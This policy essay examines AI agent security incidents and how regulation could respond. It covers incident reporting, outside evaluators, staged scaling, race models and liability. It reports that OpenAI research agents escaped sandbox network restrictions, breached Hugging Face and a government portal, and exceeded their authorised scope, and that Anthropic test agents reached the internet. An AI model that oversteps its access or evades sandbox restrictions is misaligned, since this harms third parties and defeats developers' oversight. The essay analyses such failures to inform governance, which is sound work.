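Anthropic's review is good evidence that sharing incidents works, since OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to breaches it had missed for months. But OpenAI disclosed this only after its agents had hacked another company. Other developers could have checked their own tests two months sooner if OpenAI had told them in late May that agents were getting onto the internet. A useful reporting rule would have to cover near misses like the one in May. California's definition of a critical incident, as discussed above, might not even cover the July breach.

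Agents can also cross borders without anyone intending it, as when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy analyst Paul Triolo argues that the new US-China channel first needs domestic reporting rules in both countries, then an agreed threshold for alerts.

Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face breach would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold is better for learning but could flood leaders with minor reports. The governments could use two thresholds, so that technical staff exchange reports of small incidents and leaders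 hear only about serious ones.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. It includes an AI-generated entry on the Claude breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The monitor can help researchers spot trends, but it relies on public information, so it cannot include near misses that companies have kept private.

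Companies have reasons to keep quiet. The week OpenAI published its report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it over the breach, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. A company that expects every admission to become evidence may write down less. Governments could promise not to fine companies based on what they report promptly, while keeping heavier penalties for concealment. This would make some negligent developers harder to punish, but it would give regulators information they would otherwise get late or not at all.

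### Risk assessment before training

Before training its model, a developer could have predicted some of the conditions that made the flaws in Artifactory dangerous, though not the flaws themselves. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be more persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and planned to test its hacking skills with safeguards switched off. An assessor could have asked what would happen if such a model got stuck, and which shared services it could reach from the sandbox.

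This works only if the assessment covers testing and internal use as well as release. The model that drove the breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The assessment also needs updating, because by May the training records would have provided much better evidence than anyone had at the start.

Staff can treat the assessment as paperwork, copying last year's and changing the model's name without learning anything. A regulator could make that harder by asking for a few specific predictions, such as how often the model will try to get around restrictions, and comparing them with what the developer later finds. A wrong prediction should lead to a closer look before training continues, but not necessarily to a penalty.

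### Outside evaluators

A second opinion can greatly reduce the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each of the 10 developers also needs approval from an outside evaluator, who has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging the step safe. The chance that both are wrong about a given developer's step is 0.25%, and the chance of at least one such failure among the 10 falls from 40% to about 2.5%. But if the evaluator only reads the developer's own test results, it will tend to make the same mistakes, and much of this benefit disappears.

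Anthropic's incidents show that an outside evaluator isn't necessarily an effective check. A separate company supplied the test environment, and both it and Anthropic missed the internet connection. Somebody has to be responsible for looking at the problem and have enough access to see it.

METR's investigation had better access than most. OpenAI shared more than 1,000 unredacted records of agents' work, and METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. METR says it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

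The scope excluded the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The public account of who knew what in May therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, as does the claim that its new monitoring would have worked.

According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the planned fixes address them. METR says this could take weeks or months, but a narrower investigation could provide basic facts sooner. A regulator could require both after a serious incident, so that investigators would not need the developer's invitation.

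### Scaling in stages

Staged scaling means increasing a model's size or abilities in steps, with limits set beforehand and tests between steps. It is the remedy closest to Collingridge's advice, because the developer learns something from each step before committing to the next. A developer moving from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP could take four steps, each using about three times as much compute as the last. Testing for six weeks after each step would add 24 weeks, or less if some of the work overlapped.

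That is a long delay for a company with close rivals, so few will accept it unless the others do too. Compute alone is also not enough to define the steps. OpenAI's research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident, and differed partly in its training for persistence and collaboration. A rule that required new tests only after a large increase in compute might have missed it. New tests should also follow when a developer trains a model to work longer, cooperate with other agents or use more powerful tools.

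### Would regulators foresee any more?

Critics of these remedies argue that regulators foresee consequences no better than developers do. Developers have more engineers, see the evidence first and can pay specialists far more than a government can. An official reviewing OpenAI's plans in April would probably not have predicted that 1,200 agents would organise themselves on a message board. Even METR's researchers, working inside OpenAI afterwards, had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Regulators may also focus on preventing a repeat of the last accident, leaving companies less time to look for new dangers.

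This is convincing for harms that nobody could have known about, but a regulator can, without better foresight, find out what a company's staff have already seen. If someone had asked OpenAI in early June whether any agent had reached the internet without permission, the correct answer would have been yes, and at least one internal team could have given it. Anthropic wrongly believed that its test environments were sealed, and a request to verify this would have required it to look for a connection.

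A regulator can also compare reports from companies that do not share information with each other. One unauthorised connection may look like a technical fault, but similar reports from several developers suggest that they are all making the same mistake. To keep this advantage, the regulator should not require every developer to use the same test, because they would then all miss any danger that the test does not detect.

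## Why do some developers see the risk and go on?

OpenAI and Anthropic did not expect their agents to break into other organisations' systems. But both expect future models to be capable of much worse, and they keep building them.

Developers who see the risk and go on usually say that a rival would build the same systems anyway, or that the benefits justify the risk. Economists would add that most of the harm would fall on other people, a reason companies rarely give for themselves.

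### Others would bear most of the harm

Suppose a new model would earn its developer B, but has a probability p of causing a disaster that costs everyone H in total. If the developer would bear only a share s of that harm, and cares only about its own money, it goes on whenever:

B > p × s × H

Suppose B is $50 billion, p is 1%, H is $20 trillion and s is 1%. The developer's expected loss is 1% × 1% × $20 trillion, or $2 billion, so it expects a net gain of $48 billion. The expected loss to everyone is 1% × $20 trillion, or $200 billion. The developer therefore goes on even if the model's total benefits, including the developer's $50 billion, are only $100 billion.

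On these figures, the model is worth building for society only if the chance of disaster is below 0.5%, but the developer would accept a chance of up to 25%. A 1% chance would deter the developer only if it had to bear a quarter of the harm, or $5 trillion, far more than most companies could pay.

A disaster that killed everyone would also kill the developer's owners and staff, which gives them a selfish reason to be careful. But they would be counting only their own lives, not the other eight billion. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make a similar assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where they model an AI race in which a disaster matters to companies only because it ends their profits. They note that companies would find it easier to slow down if they also counted the losses to society. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists such races among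 the social conditions that make a catastrophe more likely, because competing teams take risks that society would consider irresponsible.

Anthropic came closest of any company to stating this incentive itself when it warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). Companies have to disclose such risks, so the warning is evidence that the incentive exists, but not that Anthropic gives in to it. The formula also leaves out conscience. A founder who would be horrified to cause a disaster has more to lose than appears in the company's accounts.

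### A rival would do it anyway

Anthropic has used this argument to explain why it exists. Lawfare, a legal publication, quotes the company as calling its work "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the frontier to others.

If a company stopped for a year, a rival would almost certainly pass it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Probably few of these could train a frontier model, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

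*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this pressure affects safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

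A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds first, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e times the safety level. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

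safety level = μ / (e × n)

chance of disaster = 1 − μ / (e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
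|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity generally raise the risk here. More surprisingly, information can raise it too, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that knows a rival is just behind. But when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut corners.

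Nobody can measure μ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in this model leaves every company with nothing. A real developer might survive an accident that ruined many other people, so it would have more reason to cut corners than a developer in the model.

### Could rivals slow down together?

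In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and never see how the others respond. Fudenberg and Koh's model has two companies that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. The danger begins when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, and it grows as that gap widens.

If the danger is low compared with the profits, both companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and it is in the leader's own interest to pause until safety research catches up. In between, the companies may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Restraint is easier when safety research is faster and companies are more patient, but harder when a company can hide its internal progress and build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

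This seems to contradict Armstrong's result that information is dangerous, but companies in the newer model can see a rival slow down and do the same. Real companies can do this too, so regulators have good reason to want more openness about what developers are doing internally. Armstrong's result is still a reason not to publish who is ahead without also showing who is holding back.

Whether developers stop also depends on how much they trust each other to stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies keep racing until disaster if they think their rival will probably never stop. With more trust, both could stop immediately. Openness doesn't always help in the paper, because a company that expects to find out quickly when its rival stops may prefer to let the rival stop first.

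Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Both may well have been sincere. Every company in a race can correctly believe that stopping alone would achieve little, even if all would be better off stopping together.

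The pressure to go on may be strongest for whoever is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 study with human participants, supports this, though a simplified game is weak evidence about how companies behave. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem between countries. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, the sprint ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. If companies behave the same way, a leader may gain more by sharing evidence of danger with its rivals than by extending its lead.

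### Does a careful developer add to the risk or replace it?

Even if a rival really would go on, that doesn't justify joining in. It depends on what joining does to the total risk. Suppose a careless rival will run a 5% risk of disaster whatever happens, and a careful developer would run a 1% risk. If both go on and their risks are independent, the total is:

1 − (0.95 × 0.99) = 5.95%

If the careful developer instead takes the rival's place, the total falls to 1%, though these figures are only illustrative. The careful developer could also influence how the rival behaves.

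| What the careful developer does | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Stays out | 5% |
| Joins, and the rival carries on as before | 5.95% |
| Joins and displaces the rival | 1% |
| Joins, and the rival hurries, raising its own risk to 7% | 7.93% |
| Joins, and the rival copies its precautions, lowering its own risk to 3% | 3.97% |

Joining lowers the expected risk only if the careful developer has at least a 19% chance of displacing the rival, assuming the rival would otherwise carry on unchanged. If failing to displace the rival would make it hurry, the required chance rises to 42%.

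Anthropic doesn't appear to have displaced anyone, since OpenAI, Google and the other large developers are all still competing. Amodei relies more on influencing competitors than on displacing them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good practices to avoid losing staff and customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

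In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages other developers to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even the highest safety standard in that race "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the safety gains don't justify encouraging the race to superintelligence. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators is some evidence that Anthropic influences other developers, but Mowshowitz says that neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised.

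Nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic, so neither side can prove its case. The company has clearly influenced some safety practices. It has also been one of the industry's strongest competitors, and the effect of that competition on its rivals' speed is much harder to measure. An argument that depends so heavily on displacement or influence should at least include evidence of one or the other.

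### The benefits are worth the risk

The expected benefits of AI are a reason to go on even for a developer without rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

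If he is right about benefits on that scale, the developer's interests may align with everyone else's. In the first example, society should refuse the model because its total benefits are $100 billion and the expected harm is $200 billion. If the total benefits were $1 trillion instead, society should accept it. Waiting also harms some people. Getting a cure a year late may not hurt a healthy person, but a patient who dies during that year never receives it.

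Someone who accepts all this can still want to slow down if the extra time reduces the risk enough. Suppose that a year's delay costs $300 billion in postponed benefits (another invented figure) and that a disaster would cost $20 trillion. If the delay cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1%, it prevents $400 billion in expected losses and is worthwhile, but if it cuts the chance only to 2%, it prevents $200 billion, which is less than the delay costs.

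Amodei changed his mind about slowing down for a similar reason. He thinks it made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

The people who would suffer from a disaster have not agreed to the risk, and many of them might weigh the benefits differently. A company doesn't gain their consent by sincerely believing that it is acting for everyone. This is a good reason for public institutions to set the acceptable level of risk, even if a developer's own estimate turns out to be right.

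### The danger is exaggerated

Some researchers deny that developers are taking a large risk. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has long dismissed fears that AI will take over the world. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy reported his view that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and agents, will not lead to human-level intelligence.

If he is right, and the chance of disaster is 0.01% instead of 1%, the expected harm to everyone in the earlier calculation falls from $200 billion to $2 billion, and a model with $100 billion in benefits is easily worth building. A developer that goes on for this reason isn't ignoring anyone's interests, and a rule that stopped it would do more harm than good.

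LeCun's argument is much stronger against predictions of superintelligence than against warnings about hacking. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only enough skill at one kind of work, not human-level intelligence in everything. LeCun has started a company that takes a different approach to AI, so he has a commercial interest in language models being a dead end. But those who warn about the models often sell them, so commercial interests can't settle the question.

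### What did Anthropic do in 2026?

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed this promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This change turns the argument about rivals into company policy. It doesn't show why Anthropic found the argument convincing, since a company could have made the same change because it feared careless rivals or because it feared losing revenue.

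Amodei published the first of his essays on pace in September. Anthropic committed on its own to one step of his three-step plan, giving outside evaluators employee-like access, but the other two, coordination within democratic countries and then worldwide, depend on other people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised the same access. Elon Musk also agreed, but he thought companies were more likely to hold back new capabilities from the public than to slow research itself, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In that case, the most capable models could still operate inside the companies. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

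More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace frontier AI. The letter is good evidence that the concern extends well beyond a few chief executives. But signing requires little sacrifice, and employees who sign don't control their companies' training schedules.

Critics also questioned Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for restraint. A slowdown can protect whoever is ahead. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes reactions to Amodei's call that range from dismissing it as a marketing ploy to saying it does not go nearly far enough.

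Financial pressure alone doesn't explain the essay. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that such pressure can speed companies up or slow them down. A company that must show growth to attract money has a reason to release products faster, while one that can't pay for enough computing may postpone training.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" in so close a race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work was not far enough along by January.

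Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Small-scale research and development continues while the company delays pretraining its next model.

Another measure is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could lengthen over time. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer.

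Anthropic gave something up to take these steps, so they are better evidence of concern than an essay. But one of the delay's main purposes is to protect the model's weights, which are also the company's most valuable property. Tech Trenches adds that outsiders can't check the original or the new start date, and that Anthropic released new models on 9 November, shortly before its shares began trading.

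Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. But index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

Six weeks is also a small loss compared with what the company has gained by speeding up. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if progress stopped completely for six weeks of a year, the other 46 would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

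Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly small. He calculates that if Anthropic needed six more generations of models to reach the point of no return, waiting 14 days for each would delay it by 84 days. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. His conclusion follows if the danger is as great as he believes and stopping would delay it. Amodei would reply that less careful developers would soon take Anthropic's place.

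### What about OpenAI and Meta?

In August 2026, after the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would pause part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, until 28 August. In September, after another agent got around network restrictions, the company paused further training and evaluation of its most capable models, and uses that gave them access to tools.

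Later that month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI took these steps without waiting for its rivals to stop, so a developer can pause alone despite competition, at least for a few weeks. The steps are weaker evidence about motive, because a company that cared only about profit might have shelved the same model. The breach had brought a subpoena and damaging publicity, so OpenAI's mistakes were hurting the company itself more than before. Customers also have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

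In September, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need a joint slowdown, according to ETV Bharat. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. The best argument for his position is that each company knows its own models best and can hold back a dangerous one without stopping everyone else's safe ones. A joint slowdown could also make it harder for companies that are behind to catch up, which gives Meta a commercial reason to oppose one.

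But the position depends on every company noticing the danger and accepting what it would lose by waiting. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also sounds less relaxed than Zuckerberg. On 22 November he warned against a "handover" of society to AI and called for researchers to leave the "default path", VOA reports. He did not call for a slowdown in the remarks VOA quotes, so he and Zuckerberg may still agree on policy.

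### Would they accept a rule that applied to everyone?

A company's response to a binding rule for all developers would reveal more about its reasons for going on than a voluntary pause would. A company that goes on only because its rivals would is likely to welcome the rule. One that relies on other people to bear the harm is likely to resist the rule and any attempt to make it pay for that harm. One that believes the benefits outweigh the risk is likely to oppose a complete halt, even if every rival stopped too.

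Amodei supports mandatory testing and would let authorities block dangerous training runs, Mynavi News reports. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they followed the safety rules. These positions fit the argument about rivals much better than they fit indifference to other people's losses. However, a large company can afford compliance costs that might keep smaller competitors out.

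Amodei is less clear about a complete halt. In January he said he would prefer a pause if everyone joined. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. A universal pause would remove only the first objection. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and suspects he would not.

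## Can liability, fines and licences stop a developer that accepts the risk?

A developer that would welcome a binding rule for everyone needs little pressure. A developer that continues because other people would bear most of the harm will stop only if the law takes away its gain or makes it pay for enough of the harm. The company in the earlier example could gain $50 billion from a model with a 1% chance of causing a $20 trillion disaster. It could face full liability for the disaster, or the largest percentage fine in current frontier AI law, and still expect to profit. A licensing requirement could stop it, but a regulator would have to judge the risk before any harm had occurred.

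### What the developer knew

The Model Penal Code, which many American states have used as a template for their criminal law, ranks four states of mind. People act with purpose if they want the harm, and with knowledge if they are practically certain it will result. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they fail to notice such a risk when a reasonable person would have noticed it.

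A developer that accepts a 1% chance of disaster is far from certain of causing one, so it is reckless at most. Its lawyers could still argue that the benefits justified the risk. German courts may go further and find that someone who recognises a possible harm and accepts it acted intentionally.

A plaintiff in an American civil suit can usually win compensation by proving negligence. Punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish, generally require malice or reckless indifference, so what the developer foresaw can greatly affect how much it pays. Lawyers therefore look for internal warnings. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025 and alleged that the company had compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch a chatbot model before a Google release. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly.

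In California, a company generally owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if a senior person took part in it, approved it or knew of the danger. This gives companies a reason not to report bad news to senior people. The OpenAI leaders responsible for incident response did not know everything that other staff had seen before the Hugging Face breach, though nothing suggests that anyone kept it from them on purpose.

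*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a similar problem with testing. A company can use its test records to show that it was careful, but its opponents can use the same records to prove what caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. If the company never runs the test, its opponents have less evidence. American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but someone has to prove that the company already suspected the danger.

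Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could impose extra damages on a developer that causes harm and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose it, so that failing to investigate would cost the developer more than investigating. He doubts that any change to liability can fully remove the problem, which is one of his main reasons for wanting regulation that applies before harm occurs.

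### Negligence and strict liability

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was careless to leave a barge unattended in New York Harbor, where it broke loose and sank. He reasoned that someone is negligent if they skip a precaution and:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

If the precaution only reduces the probability of a disaster, its cost should be compared with the reduction in expected harm. Suppose the developer could spend $5 billion on extra testing and cut the chance of a $20 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The testing would prevent 0.5% × $20 trillion, or $100 billion, in expected harm, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent.

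Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to uncommon activities that remain very dangerous even when people take care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He wants courts or legislators to treat frontier AI in a similar way.

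Weil's main reason is that victims would not have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Sometimes the only effective precaution is not to build the model, and Weil thinks a court applying negligence law would not require that. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a 2014 case in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. This is a good answer for a model that a company releases despite alarming test results. It is less convincing for a decision to start training, when a court would have much less evidence to examine.

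Ramakrishnan's strongest objection to strict liability is that it could discourage a release that does more good than harm. A developer that publishes a model with hacking skills might have to pay for every attack that criminals carry out with it, but would earn nothing from the attacks that defenders prevent with it. Under negligence law, a court can count the prevented attacks as a benefit when it decides whether the release was reasonable.

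Both rules leave gaps. American negligence law rarely requires people to avoid causing purely financial losses, so Ramakrishnan thinks courts may need to recognise new duties when a model commits fraud or breaks into computers. A company in Hugging Face's position could face this problem. Product liability might not help it either, because OpenAI was testing the agents internally and had not sold them to anyone.

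### When the developer cannot pay

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better than safety regulation when the people creating a risk understand it better than a regulator would. Liability can also be cheaper, because courts act only after somebody has been harmed, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. Regulation works better when the people responsible could not pay for the harm or would probably never be sued.

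Frontier developers know more about their models than any regulator does, which is an argument for liability. But they could not pay for the worst harms, and some would be hard to sue. If criminals attack a hospital using an open-weight model, the hospital may be unable to prove which model they used, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers has logs. As Ramakrishnan notes, this gives developers a reason to release open weights, which is more dangerous.

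Shavell returned to the question of payment in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A judgment-proof person or company cannot pay for the harm it causes, so the threat of damages does not fully deter it. If the developer in the example is worth $1 trillion, the most it can lose in court is $1 trillion, even though the disaster costs $20 trillion. Its expected payment is:

1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

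This is 5% of the $200 billion in expected harm, and a fifth of the developer's $50 billion gain. The developer would still go ahead if the chance of disaster were anywhere below 5%, though on the earlier figures building the model is worthwhile for society only if the chance is below 0.5%. Even this calculation assumes that every victim wins in court and that the company keeps its full value after the disaster. Its shares would more likely collapse, leaving less money to pay victims.

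The same limit affects which precautions a developer takes. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer has $5 billion in assets and could cause $200 billion in harm. The last two columns follow from his figures, assuming strict liability.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's total expected cost | Society's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
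| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive measures, but the developer saves money by stopping at the basic ones.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives the developer a better reason to do more, because a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. On these figures, that works only if courts don't require too much. If a court would accept the advanced measures as reasonable, the developer pays $50 million for them and escapes liability, which is better than $60 million for the basic ones. But if the court would require the comprehensive measures, the developer is still better off taking the basic ones and risking bankruptcy.

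The prospect of bankruptcy can also make a developer more reckless after an accident. Ramakrishnan describes a company awaiting the verdict after causing more harm than it can pay for. It has little left to lose, so it may take a large new risk in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### What a fine has to exceed

An authority can fine a developer for skipping a test even if nothing goes wrong, so it does not have to wait for the 1% case. If it detects and punishes a violation with probability d and imposes a sanction S, it deters a developer that cares only about money when:

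d × S > gain from the violation

Suppose the developer has $100 billion in annual turnover. The maximum European fine, 3% of turnover, would be $3 billion. Even if detection were certain, this would be far less than the $50 billion the developer expects to gain from building the model. With a 50% chance of detection, a fine would have to exceed $100 billion to deter the developer. With a chance below 5%, it would have to exceed the company's value.

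A $3 billion fine could easily make a developer run a safety test, because skipping the test saves much less than a very profitable model would earn. If the test costs $10 million, the fine deters skipping it as long as the chance of detection is above about 0.33%. Current fines can therefore make developers that intend to build anyway take fairly cheap precautions, but they cannot make them give up a very profitable model.

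American federal policy is weak on both checking compliance and penalising violations. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that they must report and fix security incidents. UA.News, relaying Anadolu Agency, notes that the report of this requirement did not specify how anyone would check compliance or what the sanctions would be. The voluntary White House accord from September does not require companies to publish their audits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

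Detection is also slow. CNA reports in *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* that developers often disclosed their agents' break-ins weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Bad publicity adds to S even without a fine, but it affects a company selling to cautious businesses more than one with a rich owner and few customers.

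### Taking away the gain

A regulator that refuses or withdraws a licence stops the developer from earning the $50 billion, whether or not the developer could pay fines or damages. If the developer has already spent $10 billion on training (an invented figure), it loses that too, so being stopped is as bad for it as a $60 billion fine.

A developer that thinks of training without a licence has to weigh these losses against the chance of getting away with it. With probability d, the regulator stops it before it earns anything. Going on does not pay when:

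(1 − d) × $50 billion < d × $10 billion

This is true when d is above about 83%. A chance that high is realistic for a run that uses 100,000 chips at a single site, which inspectors could probably find, but much less realistic for a small run. Withdrawing a licence also achieves little after a developer has published a model's weights.

Deciding when to refuse a licence is harder. On the earlier figures, a regulator should refuse one if the chance of disaster is 1% but grant it if the chance is 0.4%. Nobody can currently measure a new model's risk that precisely. Legislators could require the developer to prove that its model is safe enough, but if no developer can do so, the requirement would have the same effect as a ban.

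The regulator also needs staff who understand the evidence, access to the model before release, and enough independence to refuse a company that its own government wants to succeed. Like other costly rules, licensing can favour large companies over small ones. Supporters of liability rightly point out that a court does not have to predict harm, since it can wait until the harm has occurred.

Even without a licensing law, American officials have delayed models. Congressman Ted Lieu complained in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had awkwardly resorted to an export law to delay Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for a time, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). Under a proper licensing law, developers would at least know in advance what they have to show, and they could appeal.

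### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

A developer could not pay for $20 trillion in damage, and nobody would be left to sue it if its model wiped out humanity. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes that when a model causes a smaller harm that could have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophic risk the developer had taken.

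Suppose the model in the example has a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident through the same weakness that could cause the disaster. To make the developer pay for all $200 billion in expected harm, a court would have to award $200 billion ÷ 20%, or $1 trillion, after the smaller accident, which would take everything the company is worth. If the chance of a smaller accident were 50%, an award of $400 billion would be enough. If it were 2%, the award would have to be $10 trillion, and the company would be judgment-proof again.

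A smaller award would deter this developer, because the expected award only has to exceed its $50 billion gain. If the chance of having to pay is 20%, an award of just over $250 billion would be enough. But if the chance is 2%, even an award that took the whole company would have an expected cost of only $20 billion, so the developer would still go ahead.

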